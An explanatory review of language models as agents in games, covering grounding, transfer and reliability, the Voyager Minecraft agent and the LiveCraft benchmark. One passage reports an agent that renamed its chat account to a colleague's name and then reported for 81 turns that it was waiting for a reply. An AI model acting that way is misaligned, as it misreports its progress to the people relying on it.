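# Language models in games and medical diagnosis: what case studies show about grounding and reliability

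## What grounding, transfer and reliability mean when a language model enters a domain

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. That text includes a great deal about games and medicine, although developers do not build the model to play a particular game or read a particular kind of medical scan. Since 2023, researchers have used general models in both fields, often without further training. Two early examples are Voyager, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to explore the building game Minecraft, and ChatCAD, which adds a language model to chest X-ray software.

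Using a language model in a particular domain raises two practical questions: how far the knowledge it learned from text carries over, and how far a good test result predicts dependable use. Authors addressing these questions often use the terms grounding, transfer and reliability, but they use them, especially grounding, in more than one sense.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and estimates a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares that estimate with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. After training, a user supplies a prompt for the model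 to continue. If the prompt contains a list of symptoms and a request for likely causes, the most probable continuation reads like a diagnosis. Many current models also accept images in the prompt.

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. To play a game or work through a patient's record, it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions, keeps its notes and handles errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The core of a harness is a loop, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes. The software sends the model the current state, searches the reply for tool calls, runs those tools, returns the results and repeats until the task counts as complete. A tool is any action the software can perform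 on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a calculation or a key press.

Suppose the harness for a Minecraft agent sends the model the line "you are in a forest and hold three logs", and the model replies with a command to make planks. The harness runs the command and adds the result, either the new inventory or an error message, to the next prompt. This feedback usually doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the harness drops it from the prompt, the model has no record of it.

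A language model's harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where its notes are kept, when checks run and when to stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives roughly this list). These choices affect scores. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a programming test on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. The sixfold ratio is shaky because the counts are so small, but the difference is a good reason to read any score as the score of a model and a harness together. The boundary between the two also changes over time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* notes that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, and that developers now train leading models with specific harnesses.

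### Two senses of grounding

The older sense of grounding is philosophical. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them. He proposed tying elementary symbols to perception. The word "horse" would rest on internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and on learned detectors for the features that distinguish a horse from a mule.

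In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply this argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much text it sees, because its training data contains no information about those intentions. In their example, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other castaway is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

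Bender and Koller's claim is narrower than summaries suggest. They grant that text together with some form of grounding data could teach meaning, and that program code on the web offers a weak version of this, since it includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. The weak part of their argument is the prediction that the octopus would give itself away. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that models already gave plausible replies to the type of question that was supposed to expose it. A defender can still say that plausible replies are not meaning, but then no test of behaviour will settle the matter.

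Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object to a different part of the argument. They give the example of Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did). Luke texts this to a friend. He has no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, yet his message is about Peano, and wrong about him. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the letters would not refer to anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history runs back through a community of speakers to the man. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may also refer, even if the model has had no contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that they do. The answer depends on whether a language model counts as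 part of the speech community, and they find no decisive consideration either way.

Luke's message also shows why the outcome of this debate is of limited help to a doctor. His words refer to Peano but are false, and a chatbot's words could likewise refer fully to a patient's left lung and still be wrong about it.

Engineers use "grounding" in a more mundane sense, to mean the connection between what a model writes or does and the actual situation, whether that is the screen, the game state, the image, the patient or a checked source. Of the five notions that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish, the nearest is epistemic grounding, a link between language and a store of knowledge. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that searched a base of rules and facts about blood infections to suggest diagnoses and treatments. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) has a stricter, commercial version, which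 requires an independent channel to confirm the facts, such as a payment that cleared or a shipment that arrived. A philosophy paper, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), separates the constraint that a model inherits from its training from live correction by tools, records, checkers or reviewers, and credits that correction to the whole arrangement around the model. Trials in games and clinics test grounding in the engineering sense and do not settle the philosophical question.

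Grounding in a source is also different from truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers Canberra when asked for a capital, although nothing in the evidence it was given supports the answer. The model learned the fact in training. A grounding check would reject this true answer but pass a false one that faithfully repeats a mistaken source. In medicine, that source may well be another software system that makes errors.

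An agent can also lose its grounding partway through a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The screen showed evidence of the mistake twice, but the agent did not act on it.

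### What a success shows about transfer

Transfer means using knowledge from general training in a domain or on a task that the developers did not train the model for. The word can cover several different ways that a general model plays a game well or names the right disease. The model may be recalling facts about the domain because the game's wiki, or the very case, was in its training text. It may be reasoning from facts in the prompt in a way that would also work in other domains. Or it may be learning during the task, using examples, error messages and saved notes to improve its later moves. Most successes mix these, and the proportion matters because recall fails when the game is new or the patient is unlike the published cases.

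In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds in text characters and showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a few examples of direction words such as "left" or "north" matched to positions. GPT-3 then handled direction words that the examples had left out. It still did so when the researchers rotated the whole world, so it was not just repeating where north usually is. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it failed when Patel and Pavlick scrambled the mapping at random, so the examples alone were not enough either. The model had learned the relations among the words in training, and it used the examples to map those relations onto the grid.

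The general method is to change a familiar task and see how much of the model's performance remains. van Duijn and colleagues collect several results of this kind. Models scored much lower on arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of English words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. These figures come from old models and will not hold for current ones, but they are a reason for caution about any test whose answers look like ordinary text.

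How well a model uses a fact can also depend on whether it learned the fact in training or was given it in the prompt. Models that learned in training that A is B often could not answer the question when it started from B. For example, they could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They had no such trouble when the facts were in the prompt. So a model may hold the relevant medical or game knowledge and fail to use it until the harness or a person puts it in the prompt.

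### Reliability and average accuracy

Reliability is how consistently a system is right across repeated runs, varied inputs and real conditions. A single test score is an average, so it can hide inconsistency. For example, an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt would both average 50%. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any of them.

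Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always or never solves the task gets 1, one that solves it half the time gets 0, and one that solves it in four runs out of five gets only 0.36. They also measure robustness (whether rephrased instructions or broken tools lower the score), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for web research and one for simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. The models handled faulty tools well, but many still did worse when the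 same instructions were reworded. The study used one harness per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another harness could produce a different reliability profile.

Long tasks widen the gap between accuracy and dependable use. Take a task of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and assume that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, a figure that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also gives. Now let the harness retry:

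| What happens after a failed step | Chance that one step ends well | Chance that all 100 do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.99 | about 37% |
| Half of the failures come to notice, one retry each | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99495 | about 60% |
| Every failure comes to notice, one retry each | 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999 | about 99% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. Only the share of errors that somebody or something catches has changed.

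Assuming that half of errors are caught is not too pessimistic. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in the tools that agents used. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Using those rates in the calculation above would give about 91% and 66%, respectively.

Treating steps as independent is a simplification, and Wang and colleagues use the formula only as a baseline. One error seems to make another more likely. With one programming agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though hard edits probably account for some of the gap. Recovering from errors, by contrast, makes a long task more likely to succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million steps of the Towers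 of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without a mistake. That would be practically impossible with 99% accuracy per step and no error correction. But the prompts contained the strategy, and every step had a known right answer, which is true of few games and hardly any medical cases.

Agents can fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six systems, each made up of several cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation. The sample excludes runs in which agents caught their errors and went on to succeed, so the figures describe only failed runs and cannot be used as a general rate of missed errors.

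### Four questions to put to each case

When researchers give a game-playing model a text list of nearby objects, the model doesn't have to identify them by sight. Similarly, a diagnostic model given a written case summary doesn't have to decide what to ask the patient. Either may be a sensible design, but the score then covers only the part of the job the model still had to do.

A game often catches a model's errors automatically, since an impossible move produces an error message. An X-ray file gives no such feedback when the report on it is wrong, so a person or a separate check has to catch the error. A model that checks its own work often relies on the same information that misled it, a difficulty that Wang and colleagues stress.

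A baseline is the simpler method or human group against which researchers compare a system. A score of 80% means little unless we know what doctors or a much simpler program would have scored on the same cases. The comparison can be unfair to either side. van Duijn and colleagues mention human participants who get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither, and doctors may have to work without their usual reference tools. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the language model or the harness produced the result.

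How closely a test reflects real use depends largely on who acts on the model's output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A chatbot that drafts notes for a doctor and one that tells patients at home whether to go to hospital could run on the same model with the same test score, but the patients at home may have nobody to catch a mistake.

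## Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that explores Minecraft

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and building with them in a world made of cubes of earth, wood, stone and ore. Each new world has a different landscape, and the game has no set goal. Most players begin by making a series of tools, each of which lets them mine the material for the next. A player breaks a tree by hand to get logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and combines those at a crafting table into a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Before making iron tools, the player has to build a furnace and smelt the ore with fuel. Getting from the first log to the first diamond takes about ten steps, which many online guides and wikis describe.

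In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) put GPT-4 in control of a Minecraft character and told it to discover as many different things as possible. They did not train the model further. Voyager learned by saving programs that GPT-4 had written and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. The version of GPT-4 available at the time accepted only text, so the model received no images of the game.

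### The loop

Voyager calls GPT-4 to propose a task, write a program that carries it out, and judge whether the program succeeded.

GPT-4 proposes each task from a text description that lists the character's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger, the types of block and creature within 32 blocks, and the tasks that have succeeded or failed so far. GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, adds background by writing and answering its own questions, such as how to make a wooden pickaxe. Voyager introduces this information gradually, and includes GPT-3.5's answers only after 15 completed tasks. GPT-4 must propose one short task that is new but not too hard, such as mining three iron ore. It must not propose building, placing, planting or trading, because the text description is not enough to confirm that those have worked.

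GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program can call Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters by code, and eight commands that Wang and colleagues built on top of it. One of them, mineBlock, looks for blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the character, walks over, digs them out and picks them up. It selects blocks only by name and distance, so it can find ore behind solid rock that a human player could not see. This structured interface gives the model text descriptions and ready-made commands instead of screenshots and key presses, so the model does little of the seeing and steering itself. Later benchmarks such as *LiveCraft* (2026) test playing from the screen instead.

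Voyager's action space (the set of things it can do) is code. One program can contain loops and conditions and cover several minutes of play. A stored program for catching fish, for example, checks for a fishing rod, makes one if there is none, searches for water, walks to the edge and casts five times. GPT-4 could do the same by choosing one small action at a time, but it would have to get every choice right every time it fished.

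The harness runs the program and collects two kinds of feedback. The commands write messages into the game's chat, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and the JavaScript interpreter reports errors. In the self-verification step, a separate GPT-4 call judges whether the program completed the task. It receives the task and the character's state after the program has run, but not the chat messages, and returns a verdict and, if the task failed, advice. After a failure, all of this feedback goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 tries again. After four failed rounds, the harness records the task as failed and requests a different one. The failed task may come up again later.

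When the judge approves a program, it is saved in the skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another OpenAI model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the next task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to do it. The harness embeds that suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game, compares the result with the stored embeddings, and puts the five nearest programs in the prompt. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

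### One task, from an acacia axe to a wooden one

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", an item that doesn't exist in Minecraft. Planks from any tree make the same "wooden axe". An acacia axe sounds plausible because the game does have acacia logs and acacia planks.

GPT-4 wrote a program called craftAcaciaAxe, with the correct recipe of three planks and two sticks. When the harness ran it, the crafting command stopped at line 18 with an error because there was no item named "acacia_axe". The harness put the error and the failed program into the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrote the program as craftWoodenAxe, with the same materials and the correct item name. As usual, the judge then checks the inventory for a wooden axe. If it approves, the program goes into the library, where it can be retrieved for later tasks about axes.

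This is grounding in the engineers' sense. GPT-4 guessed by extending a pattern from its training, and the correction came from the game's own list of items. It took one round because the error message identified exactly what was wrong. Wang and colleagues had made this possible by adding checks and chat messages to the commands, so that a failure would come with a reason. The game does not always give one. A human player who is short of planks, for example, sees only an empty output slot.

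### How much Voyager found

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 rounds each, where a round is one attempt at writing and running a program. It collected 63 different items on average, which they report as 3.3 times as many as the best of the three general agent designs they compared it with. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. All three were developed for text tasks, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them for Minecraft and gave each the goal of exploring the world and getting as many items as possible.

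The table gives the average number of rounds before each design made its first tool of each material. Where fewer than three runs succeeded, the number of successful runs is in brackets.

| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
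| ReAct | never | never | never | never |

Three runs per agent is a very small sample, but Voyager's lead is wide enough to support the main comparison. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 items and AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25, so Voyager's worst run beat AutoGPT's best by more than two to one. Reflexion found five items in every run, and ReAct found between two and four. Voyager made a diamond tool, a sword, in one of its three runs. This shows that it can make one but very little about how often it would, because one success in three is statistically compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to about 90%.

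The speed figures are also weaker than they look. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT (6 rounds against 92), and they count AutoGPT as successful in all three runs. Yet their list of what AutoGPT collected in its first run contains no tools. Both could be right if that run continued past round 160 and made its tools afterwards. AutoGPT's iron figure, 135 ± 103 rounds, also suggests that at least one run went past round 160, because three runs that averaged 135 rounds and all finished within 160 could not have a standard deviation above about 43. If the first run did make its wooden tools after round 160, the other two made theirs in under 58 rounds on average. Voyager would then be at most ten times faster than those two, and the one slow run would account for much of the 15.3 figure.

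The baselines were also rather weak. AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, even if the character had gained nothing. ReAct and Reflexion had to turn "get as many items as possible" into concrete tasks with no help from the harness. So the comparison shows that a harness made for Minecraft beats three general designs adapted to the game with modest changes. Wang and colleagues left out agents that play from the screen, since Voyager's ready-made commands would make the comparison unfair, and they did not test human players. Counting rounds also favors Voyager somewhat, because each of its rounds includes a call to the judge, which ReAct and AutoGPT don't make.

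### Which parts did the work

Wang and colleagues ran ablations on six parts of the system. The largest effect came from replacing GPT-4's choice of the next task with a random pick from 101 items that Voyager had obtained at some point. The number of items found fell by 93%, to about four, roughly as many as ReAct found. This is not surprising, since a diamond sword can easily come up in a random order before the character owns a pickaxe. The result shows that order matters a great deal in Minecraft, but it is harder to tell whether GPT-4 chooses a better order than a knowledgeable person. The hand-written list that Wang and colleagues tried did worse than GPT-4, but it had only ten steps and stopped at the first diamond, so it was poorly suited to a test that counts different items.

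Removing the judge cut the number of items by 73%, to about 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge is the most important of the three kinds of feedback. Part of the loss may come from wasted rounds, though. Without a judge, the harness could not detect when a task was finished, so it spent all four rounds on each one. That allows at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds, while the full system can finish an easy task in one round. The 73% drop therefore reflects both of the judge's roles, deciding when to stop and keeping bad programs out of the library.

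In another ablation, GPT-3.5 wrote the programs while GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results. This version found about 11 items, against 19 for AutoGPT with GPT-4. When GPT-4 also wrote the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as this version. Voyager's performance therefore depended on both the harness and the model writing the programs.

The skill library mattered less than its prominence in the paper suggests, at least early on. Without it, Voyager took 7, 9 and 29 rounds to reach wooden, stone and iron tools, compared with 6, 11 and 21 with it. Each version had only three runs, so those differences could be noise. Wang and colleagues report that the version without a library levelled off in the later stages, and it never made a diamond tool. This makes sense because stored programs are most useful once tasks have many steps that the agent has done before.

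### A new world with the same rules

Wang and colleagues tested transfer most directly in a separate experiment. They put the character in a newly generated world with an empty inventory and set four tasks the agent had not done before, with a limit of 50 rounds. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. The table gives the average number of rounds and the number of successful runs.

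| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |

The library cut the rounds Voyager needed by between a fifth and a half, and raised AutoGPT's successes from zero to four in 12 attempts. But Voyager without the library still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, far more than AutoGPT with it. Most of the ability to do these "unseen" tasks must therefore have come from the feedback loop and GPT-4's training.

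The model already knew about the tasks, although they were new to the agent. A compass has the same recipe in every Minecraft world, and that recipe is widely available online. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of knowledge is important, and they describe giving GPT-3.5 pages from a Minecraft wiki as optional because the model already understood the game well. The experiment therefore tests transfer to a new landscape under the same rules, which the model had already learned.

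Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, write an agent's chance of success as S = C × R × E + G. For an agent trying to get rotten flesh, which zombies drop, C is the chance of coming across a zombie, R the chance of recognising it as a source of rotten flesh, and E the chance of then killing it. G covers success by brute force, without that recognition. GPT-4 had learned in training what zombies drop, so R was close to 1 from the start, and Voyager's results don't show how the agent would manage if it had to find that out.

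R doesn't seem to follow the other factors. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues built a game of locked doors in which two particular objects combine into a machine that produces keys, and gave everything meaningless labels so that prior knowledge was no help. Larger models in the Claude and Qwen families were better at gathering the parts and mostly better at using the machine, but less likely to build it once they held the parts. The game is small and artificial, so the result may not carry over to Minecraft. Still, it is a reason not to infer from Voyager's success at applying familiar rules that it can discover unfamiliar ones. Tests with altered or hidden rules, such as Mars and ARC-AGI-3, examine that ability.

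### Errors that the game catches and errors that get past the judge

Wang and colleagues list several errors that persisted despite this feedback. GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in the game. It tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn. It also called commands that the harness did not offer. The judge sometimes did not count spider string as proof that the character had killed a spider.

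The game or the code interpreter stops the first three mistakes. No program can produce an item that isn't in the game, such as a copper sword. A furnace won't smelt anything with cobblestone as fuel, and calling a missing command causes an error. GPT-4 can still waste up to four rounds on such a mistake.

The copper sword has since become a real item. Copper ore had been in the game since 2021 without any copper tools, according to PC Gamer's *After four long years, Mojang is finally making copper useful in Minecraft*. Minecraft's release notes for the update of 30 September 2025 list a copper sword and a copper chestplate among the additions. In 2023, GPT-4 had extended a real pattern, in which iron and gold both make swords, to a metal that had none. The same proposal would be sensible now, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which version of the game is running, and the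 model can only find that out by checking.

The spider string is a different sort of error, because the game worked correctly and the character really had killed the spider. The judge had to infer the kill from the inventory, and it didn't recognize the string as evidence. When the judge wrongly rejects a completed task, the agent wastes some rounds repeating it.

An overly lenient judge does more damage, because it lets programs that don't work into the library, where the harness can retrieve them for later tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the judge's prompt makes it possible. One worked example in the prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character killed a zombie, and another treats a full hunger bar as proof that it has eaten. The judge receives only the state after the program has run, so a program that did nothing could pass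 if the character already had rotten flesh or a full hunger bar.

Other choices in the harness reduced the consequences of errors. In ordinary Minecraft a character that dies drops everything it carries, but Voyager's character came back near the same place with its inventory intact. The ban on building and placing tasks kept the agent away from work that the judge couldn't assess. These choices are reasonable for a research prototype, and together with the retries they stop small errors from compounding over 160 rounds. But they also mean that Voyager was tested on a more forgiving version of the game.

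### What changed when the model got screenshots

Voyager played without images. Once models could accept them, researchers could test how much this had limited it. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and gave it a screenshot from the character's point of view in each of the three jobs GPT-4 had done.

Smyth and Suglia first tested the tool progression. With GPT-4o and no screenshots, Voyager needed 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 25 for an iron one. With screenshots, it needed 9, 19 and 27. In both versions, one of the three runs failed to reach iron within the 30-round limit. Screenshots made no clear difference to gathering and crafting, which the text description and ready-made commands already covered. Both versions were slower than the original Voyager, which took 6, 11 and 21 rounds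 with an older model. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the prompts suited GPT-4 better, which would mean that part of the 2023 result came from tuning the prompts to one model. Wang and colleagues had found that a second version of GPT-4 did about as well as the first, but that is a much milder test than switching to a different model.

The pictures were meant to help with building, which Voyager's instructions had ruled out. Smyth and Suglia tested the agent on five structures (a pole, a wall, a staircase, a pyramid and a portal), with ten attempts at each, half of them in worlds with completely flat ground. The judge reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, but when Smyth and Suglia checked the results by eye, only 18 were real. Both false successes were among the four reported for pyramids. The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 on natural terrain, where it often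 failed to find a level spot. It completed seven of ten poles but only one of ten portals.

This directly measures the lenient error, which the 2023 paper did not count. Two out of 20 is a small sample, but the errors occurred on complicated shapes, even though the judge had a picture. The screenshot was also useful only if the character stepped back and faced the finished structure, and Smyth and Suglia report that it sometimes chose a poor position.

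When the agent chose its own building projects, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds, over 12 runs. Smyth and Suglia present this as something the original Voyager could not do. The comparison is not quite fair, because they also deleted the lines of the prompt that discouraged construction, added encouragement to build, and told the agent to carry dirt for scaffolding. They did not test the new instructions without screenshots, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the screenshots and how much from the instructions. Wang and colleagues had already shown Voyager building a house and a portal, with people replacing the judge or the task proposer to provide visual feedback.

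### The skill library after Voyager

Voyager's loop now looks ordinary. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) notes that current coding agents come standard with code generation, feedback from running code, and management of stored skills, so a game-playing agent can get these features from a general harness. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, traces libraries of robot skills back to Voyager. Later work has tested the idea more rigorously than the 2023 paper did.

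Cost was an early obstacle. In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that running Voyager with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, instead. This version succeeded in 24 of 39 attempts on a set of 13 combat and farming tasks. Their own agent had a library of 223 skills that people had prepared, some taken from Voyager. Using a small open model trained further on Minecraft wiki text, it succeeded in 72 of 104 attempts at the same tasks. The library's program for getting a diamond worked within 15 minutes in all 120 trials. In a game with fixed rules, a good library written in advance can make up for a much weaker model, and it is more dependable than one the agent has to write itself.

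In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Voyager with GPT-5.4-mini on Crafter, a simpler game modelled on Minecraft, as a baseline for their own system. Voyager was supposed to build complex skills from simple ones. To test this, they counted how often the programs in its self-written library called each other, as a share of all possible pairs. The share was 0.0005, equivalent to about five of the 9,900 possible calls in a library of 100 programs. Their own system, which regularly rewrites and merges its programs, reached 0.149. Some of the gap arises because the share falls as a library grows, and Voyager's library only ever grows. But that growth also stopped Voyager from learning once the library no longer fitted in the model's prompt.

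Huang and colleagues also varied the number of zombies. Voyager's stored programs helped when there were few, but the benefit faded as more zombies made the game less predictable. Voyager kept writing new programs for particular encounters, each with its own copy of the same fighting routine, and never merged them into a general one. However, the experiment did not allow Voyager to retry a task from the same state, so Huang and colleagues had to remove this central part of its original design. No method they tested earned more than 30% of the game's achievements.

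Outside games, agents are now commonly extended with "skills", which are usually folders of instructions and scripts that the agent opens when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 professional tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skills before starting the task. Those agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than those of agents with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some lost time writing them, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

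Voyager, by contrast, adds a program to its library only after the program has run in the game and the judge has approved the result. Recent results suggest that self-written skills need this sort of check to be worthwhile. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise skills on the basis of test runs, and a separate reviewer could reject any revision. On 83 tasks from the same benchmark, agents with the revised skills succeeded 60.7% of the time, against 56.4% with skills written by people. The advantage disappeared when the agent did not also improve its own method of revision, and the success rate was then 55.9%. The reviewer works from the old and new versions and the evidence from the test runs, which is much more information than the final inventory that Voyager's judge used. ASPIRE, a robot system described in the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, goes further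 and adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh agent has reproduced the success.

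## LiveCraft, a test of Minecraft played from the screen

Voyager's commands located the ore, walked the character over and dug it out, so it is hard to tell from it how well a language model plays when it has to do those things itself. *LiveCraft*, a benchmark that researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group published in November 2026, varies how much of this work the model has to do. Its versions range from one that gives the model screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse to one with commands that do even more than Voyager's did.

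### The tasks and the hidden verifier

The usual route through Minecraft runs from wooden tools to diamonds, then through a hostile dimension called the Nether, and ends with a fight against the Ender Dragon. LiveCraft divides this route into eight survival stages. Each starts in a prepared world with the equipment it requires, so an agent that can't mine diamonds can still be tested on the dragon fight. In a ninth task, the agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to complete the whole route.

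The other 70 tasks are maps that Minecraft players built for each other. They include mazes, escape rooms, parkour courses (jumping from ledge to ledge) and droppers (steering down a deep shaft and landing safely). Most of the published results use 20 of these maps.

A separate program, the verifier, reads the character's inventory, position and achievements directly from the game, and the agent never sees this data. The verifier credits a checkpoint as soon as the agent meets its condition, such as owning an iron pickaxe. The score for a survival task is the percentage of checkpoints reached, and each community map is worth 100 points. An agent that dies loses time but no points. Voyager's judge had to infer a kill from the contents of an inventory, but this verifier can look up what happened.

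### Three interfaces and two clocks

The screen interface has two tools. One returns a screenshot, and the other holds keys, turns the camera or clicks for up to 20 seconds of game time and then returns another screenshot. Between calls the character stands still.

The basic tools are 26 commands for actions an ordinary player could take nearby, such as walking to a point within 64 blocks, mining one visible block or crafting one item. They also describe what is in view as text instead of showing the picture, and keep notes and a map of the explored area.

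The macro tools are 48 commands, many of which carry out long routines. One finds blocks of a given type, including ore buried in solid rock, then travels to them, mines a set number and picks them up. Others cross the landscape by digging and bridging, or handle parts of the dragon fight. A background routine eats and avoids danger without calling the model.

Each interface can run in real time, where the world keeps moving while the model thinks, or on a paused clock, where the world moves only during an action. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

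### What the interface was worth

These are the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four overall:

| Interface | Clock | Eight survival stages | 20 community maps | Ten-hour run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | real time | 30.3 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| | paused | 38.4 | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Basic tools | real time | 51.2 | 28.4 | 48.7 |
| | paused | 81.0 | 31.1 | 59.2 |
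| Macro tools | real time | 98.9 | 39.6 | 89.5 |
| | paused | 94.1 | 40.2 | 96.1 |

In real time, changing only the software around the same model raised its score on the survival stages from 30.3 to 98.9. The other three systems also did far better with macro tools, scoring between 80.6 and 95.5. No system playing from screenshots completed any of the 29 tasks, either in real time or with the clock paused. Only one ten-hour run in the study killed the dragon, and it used Opus 5.5 with macro tools and a paused clock.

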